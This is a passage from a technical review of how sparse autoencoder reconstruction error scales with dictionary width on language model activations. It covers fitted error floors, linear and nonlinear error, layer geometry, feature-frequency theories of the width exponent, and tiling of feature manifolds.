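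- An interval on the floor that covers both variation between seeds and the range of floors that fit almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei's algorithm computes the range of predictions from all near-best fits. It divides the parameter space into boxes, calculates the lowest fitting loss possible in each, and discards boxes that cannot contain a good fit.
- The formula, the averaging and normalization of the errors, and the fitting method. Li and colleagues advise against taking logarithms and fitting a straight line, a common shortcut, because it exaggerates errors at small values.
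- A comparison of models with and without a floor, using a score that penalizes extra parameters.

The comparison should also include a formula that replaces the floor with a second, slower power law. Gao and colleagues' experiment on Gaussian noise gave an exponent of 0.04. A component with that exponent and an error of 0.199 at 2^15 latents would shrink by only 5% by 2^17, and would still be 0.155 at 2^24. Over most sweeps it would be hard to distinguish from a constant, but it would approach zero as the number of latents grew.

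Zaher and colleagues compared a constant floor with three alternatives, including the two-power formula, at the six Gemma layers with enough widths. They used the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes additional parameters. The constant floor had the best score at five of the six layers. This is evidence that it describes the released dictionaries well over the widths they cover, but the widest dictionaries were also the furthest from convergence, and undertraining can flatten a curve in the same way.

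## Error that persists in released dictionaries

A fitted floor estimates how much error remains at infinite width but does not show what that error consists of. Google DeepMind and others have released their trained dictionaries, so anyone can subtract an SAE's reconstruction from the activation and study what is left. Two studies of these dictionaries address whether the remaining error is variance that no dictionary could explain.

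### What "irreducible" can mean

Gao and colleagues call the floor an irreducible loss. For an SAE, the word can stand for at least four different claims:

| The error is irreducible | What could still lower it |
|---|---|
| at this sparsity | More active latents per token |
| with this architecture | A different encoder or activation function |
| with this training | More tokens or a better learning rate |
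| for any sparse linear code | Nothing, as long as the reconstruction is a sum of a few dictionary directions |

Some published floors fall when one of these conditions changes. The GPT-4 floor falls as k rises, and the implied floor in the replay study on Llama-3.1 8B fell by a third with longer training.

The claim that any sparse linear code leaves some error is false if taken literally, because an infinitely wide dictionary can reconstruct every activation with one active latent. It could still be true of every dictionary small enough to build in practice. Proving that would take a mathematical lower bound on the error. A fitted curve isn't enough, because the training method might have missed a better dictionary of the same size.

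*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains why the minimum overlap between feature directions does not imply a floor on reconstruction error. If m unit-length directions share a space of d dimensions and m is larger than d, their squared overlaps must add up to at least m(m − d)/d. For three directions in two dimensions, the minimum is 1.5, and the toy dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) has a total of 2. These overlaps limit how cleanly a linear readout can separate features, but an SAE's encoder is nonlinear and can set the small overlaps to zero.

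### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much of an SAE's error a linear function of the activation can predict. They used 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar suite for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 texts of 1,024 tokens through the subject models and dropped the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fit the regressions on 150,000 of these and scored them on the rest.

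They first predicted the squared length of the error on each token from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The prediction explained 70 to 95% of the variation in error size between tokens, though it was worse in the first and last few layers. Their result that over 90% of the error's norm can be predicted refers to this explained variation. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation or the subject model's loss on the token, did much worse.

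They then predicted the whole error vector with a linear map, which typically explained about half of the variance, with a range of 15 to 72%. This share fell as the dictionary became wider or used more active latents. The map did more than add back a scaled copy of the activation to correct for reconstructions that are too short. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation.

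The nonlinear error is the part of the error that the linear map can't predict. Engels and colleagues measure it as a share of the activation's total variance. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, it stayed roughly constant as width grew at fixed sparsity. Wider dictionaries had lower total error because the linear part shrank.

For layer 20 of the 9B model, with about 60 active latents per token, the fitted curve is

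error = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

In the 16k-latent SAE at this layer, the linear and nonlinear parts were about equal. If the nonlinear part is half the fitted error at that width and stays constant, the curve implies the following split:

| Width | Total error | Nonlinear part | Linear part | Linear share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 50% |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.155 | 0.095 | 38% |
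| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.155 | 0.064 | 29% |
| Infinite (extrapolated) | 0.186 | 0.155 | 0.031 | 16% |

By this estimate, about five sixths of the floor is nonlinear error, and the rest is linear error that remains at any width. Engels and colleagues also found that the fitted floor is higher than the nonlinear error alone.

The nonlinear part of the error stayed constant with width in only a few middle layers. At the other layers tested, it fell somewhat with width, although those layers have fewer SAEs. Zaher and colleagues also estimate that the million-latent Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on only about a quarter of the tokens they needed to converge. If undertraining adds nonlinear error, it could hide a decline that would appear with longer training.

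Wider dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones. Engels and colleagues multiplied a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant, and the result closely matched a larger SAE's error, though less closely as the difference in width grew. Someone could therefore use a narrow SAE, which needs less compute, to find the tokens that a wider one will reconstruct badly.

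### What the two parts may contain

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues describe an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense remainder:

x = Σ wᵢyᵢ + Dense(x)

Each yᵢ is a feature's direction and wᵢ is its strength. Dense(x) is whatever does not fit into a low-dimensional linear subspace, such as noise or a nonlinear feature. An SAE that has learned the most common features leaves three kinds of error. It misses the rarer features and Dense(x), and it reconstructs the features it has learned with slightly wrong directions and strengths.

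A linear map can recover the missing features and the dense remainder if they lie in a subspace perpendicular to the learned features. It can't easily recover the inaccuracies, because these depend on the SAE's nonlinear encoder. On this reading, the linear part of the error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense remainder, and a wider dictionary can reduce it by learning more features. The nonlinear part consists mostly of errors the SAE introduces, so much of the floor would be irreducible only for this architecture.

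The model also explains why the size of the error is predictable. Suppose two features are perpendicular, one with strength 0 or 3 along the first coordinate and the other with strength 0 or 4 along the second. The squared length of the activation is then always 3x₁ + 4x₂, a linear function of the activation. For (3, 4), it is 9 + 16 = 25. The rule is only approximate when strengths vary or directions overlap. Engels and colleagues found that a linear probe predicted the squared length of the linear error more accurately than that of the nonlinear error, as one would expect if the linear error contains more missing features.

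They also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the 16k-latent dictionary's error, using about 100 million tokens. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. The latents from the linear part were also about 5 percentage points more interpretable, as measured by how well a language model could predict where a latent activates from a description it had written.

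These differences are in the expected direction but small. A new SAE left more than half of the linear part's variance unexplained. It should have reconstructed the linear part well if that part were mostly a sparse sum of ordinary unlearned features.

The assumption of perpendicular subspaces is also a problem. A dictionary with 16,384 directions in a 3,584-dimensional space generally spans the whole space, so no perpendicular directions remain for missing features. The linear map can therefore recover missing features only partly, and some of them may end up in the nonlinear part.

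Engels and colleagues tested their split on artificial activations. They replaced each activation with its SAE reconstruction, a sparse sum of known directions, and passed it through the SAE again with some latents removed. They added noise to the input to imitate the dense remainder and noise to the output to imitate the SAE's own inaccuracies. The estimates correlated with the noise they were meant to measure at 0.98 and 0.90. Input noise also correlated weakly (0.14) with the estimate of the SAE's inaccuracies.

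The method did not work on sums of random directions. Engels and colleagues generated activations from 100,000 random vectors in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and masked some of the vectors to imitate a dictionary that had not learned them. Even without added noise, the variance explained by the reconstruction and the linear prediction together changed with the number of masked vectors, when it should have stayed constant. They suggest that random vectors are a poor imitation of real activations, and other researchers have reached the same conclusion. Still, the method is only known to work on data built from an SAE's own latents.

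### Attempts to reduce the nonlinear part

To test whether the encoder causes the nonlinear error, Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions of the layer 20 SAEs and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches step by step for the combination of latents that best reconstructs each activation. They let it use at most as many latents as the original encoder had used on that token. Total error fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed.

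The encoder's choice of latents is therefore unlikely to account for much of the nonlinear error. The error could come from the decoder directions, which the search did not change, or from the activations themselves. Gradient pursuit is also greedy, so it may miss better combinations of latents.

The other approach used SAEs trained on the components that sum to the layer 20 stream, which are the stream one layer earlier and the attention and feed-forward outputs that follow it. Linear maps from the reconstructions of these components explained between 4 and 14% of the nonlinear error and up to about 10% of the total error. Explaining this small part of the error could help researchers who trace computations through a model and currently have to treat the SAE error as an unexplained input.

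The layer 20 reconstruction predicted about half of the nonlinear error. The nonlinear error is partly a function of the reconstruction, so this result is less impressive than it looks. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense component alongside the sparse dictionary, or using a penalty other than sparsity.

### Exponents at every layer

Engels and colleagues studied two layers most closely. Zaher and colleagues compared how error falls with width at every layer, using 312 SAEs for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 532 for the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Most layers have only two common widths, so the fits for the scaling exponents include no floor term.

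In both models, error rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle, dips later and rises sharply at the end. Using more active latents lowers the error without changing this pattern. The exponent starts high, reaches a low point in the middle and peaks again about five sixths of the way through. A law fitted at one layer therefore does not apply to the others, even within the same model.

Zaher and colleagues proposed that the shape of the activations explains these differences. They summarized each layer with four measures, estimated from 50,000 activations on different texts from those used to measure the error:

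- **Intrinsic dimension** is the number of directions in which activations vary locally. A curved sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although it sits in three dimensions.
- **Multi-scale curvature** measures how quickly a flat approximation gets worse as the neighborhood grows. For each activation, they fit a flat subspace to its 30 nearest neighbors and another to its 200 nearest. The measure is the increase in the share of variance that the flat subspace misses.
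- **Tangent variation** is how much the local flat approximation rotates between nearby points.
- **Heterogeneity** is how much the intrinsic dimension varies within a neighborhood.

Multi-scale curvature alone explained 93% of the variation in the exponent across the 42 layers of the 9B model and 98% in the 2B model. Layers with more curvature had shallower exponents. A rule fitted to curvature in the 2B model predicted the exponents in the 9B model with an R² of 0.92, and a rule fitted in the 9B model predicted those in the 2B model with an R² of 0.97.

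Curvature changes smoothly with depth, as many other properties of a network do. To check whether curvature was just a stand-in for depth, Zaher and colleagues divided each network into four blocks of neighboring layers and predicted the exponents in each block from the layers outside it. They dropped the layer on each side of the block because neighboring layers are very similar. For this test, they calculated the exponent directly from the errors at the two common widths. An R² below zero means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

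| Predictor of the exponent | 2B, all layers | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, all layers | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, cubic curve | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, cubic spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

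Depth fits the exponents best when the curve is fitted to every layer, but it predicts the exponents of unseen blocks poorly. The two geometric measures together predict them well, which is good evidence that a layer's geometry contains information about its exponent that depth alone does not.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to depth, because a polynomial in depth has to extrapolate when the first or last block is held out, whereas the geometric measures come from the held-out layers themselves. Any other property measured at those layers that reflects how hard they are to reconstruct could have the same advantage. Neither depth nor geometry predicted the variation that remained after Zaher and colleagues accounted for the other.

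A high curvature score can also arise without curvature. If activations were sparse sums of straight features, tokens with different active features would lie on different flat pieces. A neighborhood of 200 tokens would cover more of these pieces than one of 30, so a single flat subspace would fit it worse. The measure could therefore be partly a count of features, and its success would not by itself show that straight directions are the wrong way to describe the activations.

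### Curvature and the six fitted floors

When the fit includes a floor, the exponents at the three 2B layers are nearly equal. Zaher and colleagues therefore conclude that curvature predicts the exponent fitted without a floor largely because layers with more curvature have higher floors. Their experiments on synthetic manifolds, where they could vary curvature and intrinsic dimension separately, also support this conclusion.

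The direct evidence from real activations comes from six layers, three in each of two models. Within each model, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. Three layers can be ordered in six ways, so random orderings would match in both models about once in 36 times. Zaher and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

The widest SAEs were trained only briefly, which is another reason for caution. Zaher and colleagues argue that this affects the absolute exponents but not the comparison between layers, since every layer had the same training schedule. Their argument holds if all layers converge equally fast. If layers with more complicated geometry need more tokens, the same schedule leaves them with more extra error at the widest dictionaries, which would raise their fitted floors more than those of other layers.

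They propose that the error arises because sums of a few directions form a flat surface, while the activations lie on a curved one. Near any point, the curved surface bends away from its flat approximation by an amount proportional to the curvature times the squared distance from that point. If D is the intrinsic dimension, a code needs up to D + D(D + 1)/2 active latents to cover the flat directions and the directions of bending. At the six layers, D is about 15 to 26, so this upper limit is about 135 to 377, far above the 50 active latents at which they compare the floors.

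This leaves an error that depends on the distance between an activation and the latents that approximate it, and that distance shrinks as the dictionary grows. At infinite width, some latent points exactly at the activation and the error disappears, although Zaher and colleagues argue that it remains.

If n latents cover a surface of dimension D evenly, the distance between neighbors falls roughly as n^(−1/D). Between neighbors, the surface bends away from flat by an amount proportional to the square of that distance, so the squared error from curvature falls roughly as n^(−4/D). For D = 20, this is n^(−0.2), and going from 16,384 to about a million latents would cut the error from curvature by a factor of about 2.3. Curvature would therefore produce a slow power law instead of a floor, at least if training placed the latents well. Zaher and colleagues' conclusion is closer to a slow power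 law than to a floor. They describe an error that added width reduces only slowly over the widths they could examine, and they leave open whether it persists at infinite width.

The study covers only JumpReLU SAEs on the residual streams of two closely related models. It estimates its geometric measures from nearby points, and curvature in particular depends on the distance measure used.

### Very rare features

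The error could also consist of ordinary features too rare for current dictionaries to include. In a July 2024 note, Chris Olah of Anthropic estimated how many features might be missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary, which had about 13 million. It had features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude's knowledge also included small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah guessed there were at least a hundred such places per neighborhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or over a billion.

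Olah called these features the "dark matter" of neural networks. They may make up the great majority of all features, yet be impossible to find without much more efficient methods. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about eight times in the 8 billion tokens used to train a typical Gemma Scope SAE.

The argument is about the number of features and does not address the fitted floor. Individual rare features add little to the average error, so their combined effect depends on how many there are and how often they occur. Rare features should be learned gradually as dictionaries and datasets grow, which would produce a long, slow decline in error. Over a short range of widths, this decline could look like a floor.

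O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on medical text alone, because a dictionary of the same size should have room for rarer features when it covers a narrower subject. They used JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 16,384 to about a million latents for the larger model. At every sparsity, their SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than the corresponding Gemma Scope SAEs, and the remaining error was less linearly predictable. Both results fit the idea that the linear part of the error contains features a general dictionary has no room for.

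O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, but they report an increase in its nonlinear part, which they define as a share of total activation variance. They trained on 49 million tokens from a dataset of only about 50 million, mostly medical exam questions, so part of the improvement may come from fitting the style of those questions.

The phrase "dark matter" has since acquired other meanings. Engels and colleagues use it for unexplained activation variance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also lists two other uses. One is the share of influence that passes through error terms in a map of a model's computation, which was 39% in one Anthropic study. The other is prompts that researchers could not explain. Because these uses refer to different things, figures for them can't be treated as estimates of a single unexplained fraction.

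### Unstructured noise

Noise in the activations, which Gao and colleagues suggested, could also explain the floor. Their experiment on Gaussian noise shows that a dictionary would be slow to reconstruct such noise, but it doesn't show that activations contain much of it.

Noise would also change how to interpret the nonlinear error. Suppose noise makes up 18.6% of the activation variance, matching the fitted floor at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Suppose also that the noise is spread across directions in the same way as the rest of the activation, and that the SAE reconstructs everything except the noise. The best linear prediction of the noise is then 0.186 times the activation, which explains 18.6% of the noise variance. The linear part of the error is 0.186 × 0.186 = 0.035 of the activation variance, and the nonlinear part is the remaining 0.151.

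These figures are close to the 0.031 and 0.155 in the extrapolated split. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the split rests on a rounded estimate that half of the narrowest SAE's error is nonlinear. The nonlinear part would stay flat at smaller widths too only if a linear map recovered the missing features almost completely. But the example shows that nonlinear error does not have to come from the SAE. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that some of the dense remainder may end up in the nonlinear error.

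Two findings suggest that the error does not contain a large amount of useless noise. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the subject model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear error carries information that the model uses. Zaher and colleagues measured a low intrinsic dimension, which is hard to reconcile with noise spread evenly over thousands of dimensions, although estimates from 50,000 points tend to be too low when the true dimension is high.

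## Theories that derive the exponent from how often features occur

If rare features make up much of an SAE's error, the error should fall as the dictionary widens, at a rate that depends on how quickly features become rarer. Several theories use this idea to derive a formula for the width exponent. They also predict how many new features a wider dictionary finds, which can't be determined from an error curve alone.

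### One latent per feature

The simplest such theory comes from research on language models. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network learns discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with the most useful, and that larger networks learn more of them. To test this, they trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some far more common than others. The loss on a given puzzle typically dropped abruptly at some scale, but the average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly as a power law.

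In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath apply the same argument to SAEs, with features in place of quanta. Suppose feature i occurs on a fraction p_i of tokens and always has strength 1 along one direction. Without a latent for it, the SAE has a squared error of 1 whenever the feature occurs. Adding a latent reduces this error to zero but adds a sparsity penalty of λ, so it lowers the average loss by p_i(1 − λ).

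The best use of N latents is to cover the N most frequent features. The loss that more latents could still remove is

(1 − λ) × Σ p_i, summed over all features i > N

If frequencies follow a power law, p_i = C × i^(−(1+α)) with α > 0, an integral approximates the sum:

Σ p_i ≈ ∫ C × i^(−(1+α)) di = (C/α) × N^(−α), from N to infinity

The width exponent is therefore α. At α = 0.5, a dictionary of 100 latents misses 7.6% of all feature occurrences and a dictionary of 10,000 misses 0.77%, so making the dictionary 100 times wider cuts the loss by a factor of 10.

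In this model, the loss approaches a constant equal to the sparsity penalty on the learned features, but reconstruction error has no floor.

### Tiling a feature manifold

The derivation assumes that one latent is enough for each feature, which is not true of a feature manifold. For example, a feature's values might lie on a circle of radius 1, in a dictionary with four latents pointing along the positive and negative axes. A point at 45 degrees then needs two active latents with strengths of about 0.71 each, which add up to about 1.41. A fifth latent pointing at 45 degrees would reconstruct the point equally well with a strength of 1, so it lowers the L1 penalty. Adding a sixth latent, a seventh and so on lowers the penalty further, with each latent covering a smaller arc. Covering a manifold with many narrow latents is called tiling.

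SAEs trained on language models appear to tile real manifolds. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved structures for dates, colors and temperatures at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, then trained SAEs of five designs on that layer. Different latents responded to different stretches of a manifold. On the manifold for years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit and others for the decade. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more latents than the space containing it has dimensions. They tested only two dictionary sizes, 8 and 16 times the activation dimension, so the results do not show how much tiling grows with dictionary size.

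### Dividing latents between common and rare features

A latent that tiles a common manifold is unavailable for a rarer feature. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, worked out this trade-off for neural networks in general, and Michaud, Gorton and McGrath adapted it to SAEs. They assume that the loss on a feature with n_i latents is n_i^(−β). If β is small, the loss on a manifold keeps falling slowly as the SAE assigns more latents to it.

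The value of β should depend on the manifold's dimension. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) argue that the loss of a network fitting a function on an m-dimensional manifold falls with an exponent of about 4/m. Brill uses the same form, so β is lower for higher-dimensional manifolds.

The SAE has to choose the n_i that minimize Σ p_i n_i^(−β), with the n_i adding up to N. At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, so one more latent is worth the same amount μ on every learned feature:

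β × p_i × n_i^(−(1+β)) = μ

Solving for n_i gives

n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

Features that would get less than one latent get none. If F is the number of features found, the last of them has about one latent, so n_i = (F/i)^γ and

N = Σ (F/i)^γ, summed over i = 1 to F

The outcome depends on whether γ is above or below 1.

**If α is below β**, then γ < 1 and the sum is approximately F/(1 − γ). The number of features found is a fixed fraction, (β − α)/(1 + β), of the width. The losses on learned and missing features both fall as N^(−α), as in the model with one latent per feature.

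**If β is below α**, then γ > 1 and the sum of i^(−γ) converges to a constant, so N grows as F^γ. The number of features found therefore grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and a shrinking share of the latents goes to new features. The loss on the learned features falls as N^(−β), more slowly than the loss on the missing ones, so the total loss also falls as N^(−β).

The following table works through both cases at α = 0.5:

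| | β = 2 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Features found with 1 million latents | 500,000 | 20,000 |
| Latents on the most frequent feature | 700 | 235,000 |
| Features found with 16 million latents | 8 million | 177,000 |
| Drop in loss from 1 million to 16 million latents | 75% | 41% |

The cutoff of one latent is a convention, and moving it would change these counts but not the exponents.

The exponents describe very wide dictionaries, and in Brill's formulas the slope approaches its limiting value slowly when α and β are close. If both are 0.2, the loss falls with a slope of about 0.12 between 2^15 and 2^17 latents. A slope measured over a typical SAE sweep can therefore be well below both α and β.

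### A simulation with one manifold

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath also simulated a case in which only the most frequent feature is a manifold and every other feature needs one latent. With α = 0.5 and β much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents finds only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents tile the manifold.

Solving the allocation rule by hand gives nearly the same number. The SAE adds latents to the manifold until learning the next rare feature would help just as much, which happens when β × n^(−(1+β)) = F^(−1.5). With β = 0.05 and n + F = 100 million, F is about 2.9 million. No other β gives a noticeably smaller F, so 3 million is close to the worst case for this setup at this width.

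Minimizing the loss can mean finding fewer features. If the loss with no latents is 1, the best allocation puts 97 million latents on the manifold and 2.9 million on other features, and reaches a loss of 0.153. Swapping those two numbers would find about 33 times as many features but raise the loss to 0.182.

Tiling can also produce a power law so slow that the loss appears to have reached a floor. At β = 0.05, widening the dictionary from 10 million to 100 million latents lowers the loss only from 0.173 to 0.153.

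### Do the assumptions hold?

The calculation adds up the losses of separate features, which requires every feature to occupy a subspace perpendicular to all the others. This is impossible if the model has more features than dimensions. For example, if a token contains two missing features of strength 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.1, the squared error is 2.2 instead of 2. Such differences may largely cancel when overlaps are small and some are positive and others negative. The calculation also leaves out the difficulty of choosing the right latents from millions of overlapping directions.

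The calculation also assumes that every feature has the same strength. In general, a missing feature adds its frequency times its average squared strength to the error. If rarer features tend to be stronger, the error falls more slowly with width than it would if all features were equally strong.

The third assumption is that each latent responds to only one feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this when one feature is a special case of another. Dorrell derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy under an L1 penalty, and these rule out having a "dog" latent alongside a "labrador" latent that is active only when the "dog" latent is. An optimal dictionary would instead have a separate latent for each breed, or a "dog" latent that stays inactive on labradors, which is feature absorption.

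Latents in an optimal dictionary therefore tend to represent mutually exclusive categories, and extra latents can subdivide a common concept instead of finding a rarer one. This subdivision has the same effect as tiling but does not require a manifold. Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. The condition is necessary for an optimal dictionary but not sufficient, so this result does not show that the SAE is optimal.

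### How far splitting can go

Dorrell also considers the case of unlimited latents. Under an L1 penalty, a dictionary with one latent per data point is then an optimal solution, for the same reason that a fifth latent helps on the circle. If two latents reconstruct a point together, a single latent in the point's direction does so with less total activation.

A much narrower dictionary can be equally good if many points lie on the same ray, a half-line starting at the SAE's learned offset. Points on one ray differ only in strength, so they can share a latent, and points close enough to the offset need no latent. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on two-dimensional, cross-shaped data, only four latents activated, one for each arm.

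According to the ICML conference abstract of *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, larger SAEs can stop splitting features, but according to the fuller text, splitting continues indefinitely. These claims are compatible if splitting stops once every ray has a latent. Activations from billions of tokens probably lie on nearly as many rays as there are tokens, so practical dictionaries would be too small to reach that point. In a dictionary wide enough to do so, the number of features found would also mean little, because most latents would correspond to individual tokens.

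Dorrell's analysis lets the sparse code for each point take any value, but a real SAE has to compute the code with a simple encoder, which matters for β. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath found that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension when the points on a manifold varied in strength. They consider this probably the best argument that manifolds do not cause trouble in practice. In Dorrell's idealized setting, however, varying the strength adds no rays, so an SAE could still lower its loss by tiling the manifold.

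The encoder may account for the difference. A ReLU latent activates when the dot product of its direction with the activation exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent activates on points of strength 1 within 26 degrees of its direction and on points of strength 2 within 63 degrees. It never activates on points of strength 0.5, so no single threshold gives a narrow tile at every strength.

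TopK keeps only the latents with the highest scores. If the offsets are zero, doubling the strength of an activation doubles every score without changing their order, so TopK SAEs might keep tiling where ReLU SAEs stop. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath did not test TopK, which Gao and colleagues used for the GPT-4 sweep.

### Estimating α

To estimate α, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath sorted the latents of a few Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they activate. On logarithmic axes, the slope between the 100th and the 10,000th latent was −0.74 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000. They concluded that α would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature.

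This does not follow from their own definition. If p_i is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the slope should be −(1 + α), so an α of 0.5 would give a slope of −1.5. The measured slopes correspond to α = −0.26 and α = −0.43.

The correction reverses what the estimate implies about manifolds. The smallest β that Michaud, Gorton and McGrath measured on artificial manifolds was about 0.05. If α were between 0.5 and 0.7, that β would be far below α, and latents would pile up on common manifolds. If α is negative, any positive β is above it, and even at β = 0.05 the allocation rule gives a number of features equal to 30% of the latents for the first slope and 46% for the second.

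If α is negative, the loss also no longer follows N^(−α), because the sum over missing features has no finite limit. The loss would then depend on the total number of features.

The slopes are weak evidence for either conclusion because they are measured on latents, not features. If a feature occurs on 10% of tokens and ten latents split it evenly, each activates on 1% of tokens, so the sorted curve is flatter than the true one. Absorption also moves activations from common latents to rarer ones. If latents matched features one to one in order of frequency, both dictionaries would contain the same first 10,000 features and have the same slope, unless the SAEs differed in layer or sparsity.

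Other ways of estimating α give very different values:

| Basis for the estimate | α |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope slopes, using −(1 + α) | −0.43 to −0.26 |
| Zipf's law, frequency proportional to 1/rank | 0 |
| Language model loss against parameters, Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 |
| Language model loss against parameters, Michaud and colleagues | 0.083 |
| Language model loss against parameters, the Chinchilla study | 0.34 |
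| Percolation theory, Brill | 1 |

The three language model estimates assume that SAE features are the same as quanta, and that the number of quanta a model learns is proportional to its number of parameters. Neither assumption has much direct support. Michaud and colleagues also assumed that each prediction depends on at most one quantum, but found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes.

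Brill derives α from a model of the data. Possible inputs are points on a grid, and neighboring points belong to the same cluster if they require the same behavior. When links between neighbors are random and just frequent enough for one cluster to span the grid, cluster sizes follow a power law. In six or more dimensions, this gives α = 1. Brill measures network size by independent degrees of freedom, and there is no established conversion from these to SAE latents. An SAE with a width exponent of 1 would halve its reducible error with every doubling of width, a far faster improvement than in any published sweep on language model activations.

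### What the GPT-4 exponent could mean

The GPT-4 law has a width exponent of 0.163 at k = 32 and 0.181 at k = 50. If the allocation model holds for very wide dictionaries, the exponent is the smaller of α and β, and there are two ways to get 0.163:

| | α = 0.163, β much larger | α = 0.5, β = 0.163 |
|---|---|---|
| What extra latents mostly do | Find rarer features | Tile common manifolds |
| Loss falls as | N^(−0.163) | N^(−0.163) |
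| Features found when width grows 16-fold | 16 times as many | 8.6 times as many |

The error curve is the same in both cases, so researchers would have to count the features each dictionary finds to tell the cases apart.

A β of 0.163 is plausible. By Sharma and Kaplan's rule, it corresponds to a manifold with about 25 dimensions, and Zaher and colleagues estimated 15 to 26 dimensions at the six Gemma layers where they fitted floors. However, their estimates describe all the activations at a layer, whereas β describes a single feature. Zaher and colleagues argue, based partly on experiments with artificial manifolds, that dimension rather than frequency governs the scaling rate.

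Zipf's law offers a third possibility. *SynthSAEBench* gives its artificial features Zipfian frequencies by default because concept frequencies in natural data tend to follow power laws. In the notation used here, Zipf's law in its standard form means α = 0, the boundary of the theory. The error is then not a power law at all. If M features of equal strength exist and each needs one latent, the share of the error that remains is approximately

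ln(M/N) / (ln M + 0.58)

For M = 1 billion features, roughly Olah's guess for Claude 3 Sonnet, this gives 0.48 at 2^15 latents and 0.42 at 2^17. The GPT-4 law at k = 32 gives 0.474 and 0.419 for the same sizes. The close match is partly luck, since M is a rough guess and two points are easy to fit.

The two formulas differ more as width increases. At 2^24 latents, the Zipf formula gives 0.19 and the GPT-4 law gives 0.30. On logarithmic axes, the Zipf curve gets steeper as the dictionary approaches M latents, whereas a curve with a floor gets flatter. The Gemma Scope errors mostly flatten, which is evidence against the simple Zipf model, although training the widest dictionaries too briefly could also flatten them.

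These theories also predict how much data an SAE needs. In the model with one latent per feature, the rarest learned feature occurs on a fraction of tokens proportional to N^(−(1+α)), so it takes a number of tokens proportional to N^(1+α) for that feature to occur a fixed number of times. At α = 0.163, a dictionary four times as wide needs five times as many tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens GPT-4 SAEs needed to converge grew only as n^0.65, or about 2.5 times for the same change in width.

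The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the rarest latents contribute so little to the error that the error can level off before they have learned much. In that case, the fitted exponent is too low.

The GPT-4 exponent rises with k even though the activations, and so the features and their frequencies, are the same. This is the hardest result for a theory based only on frequencies to explain. TopK and ReLU SAEs also have different slopes on the same activations. The allocation model penalizes each active latent but doesn't limit how many can be active at once, so it has no equivalent of k. A theory of the GPT-4 law would also need to describe how many features occur together on a token, and what error remains when there are more than k of them.

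## Experiments on synthetic data with known structure

With synthetic data, experimenters know in advance how many features the data contain and whether a sparse sum could describe all of them. They cannot learn either from an error curve on a real language model's activations. Researchers have trained SAEs on pure noise, artificial manifolds and sums of thousands of planted directions.

### Noise can imitate a floor

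At k = 32, Gao and colleagues found a width exponent of 0.04 on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, compared with about 0.26 on GPT-2 small's activations.

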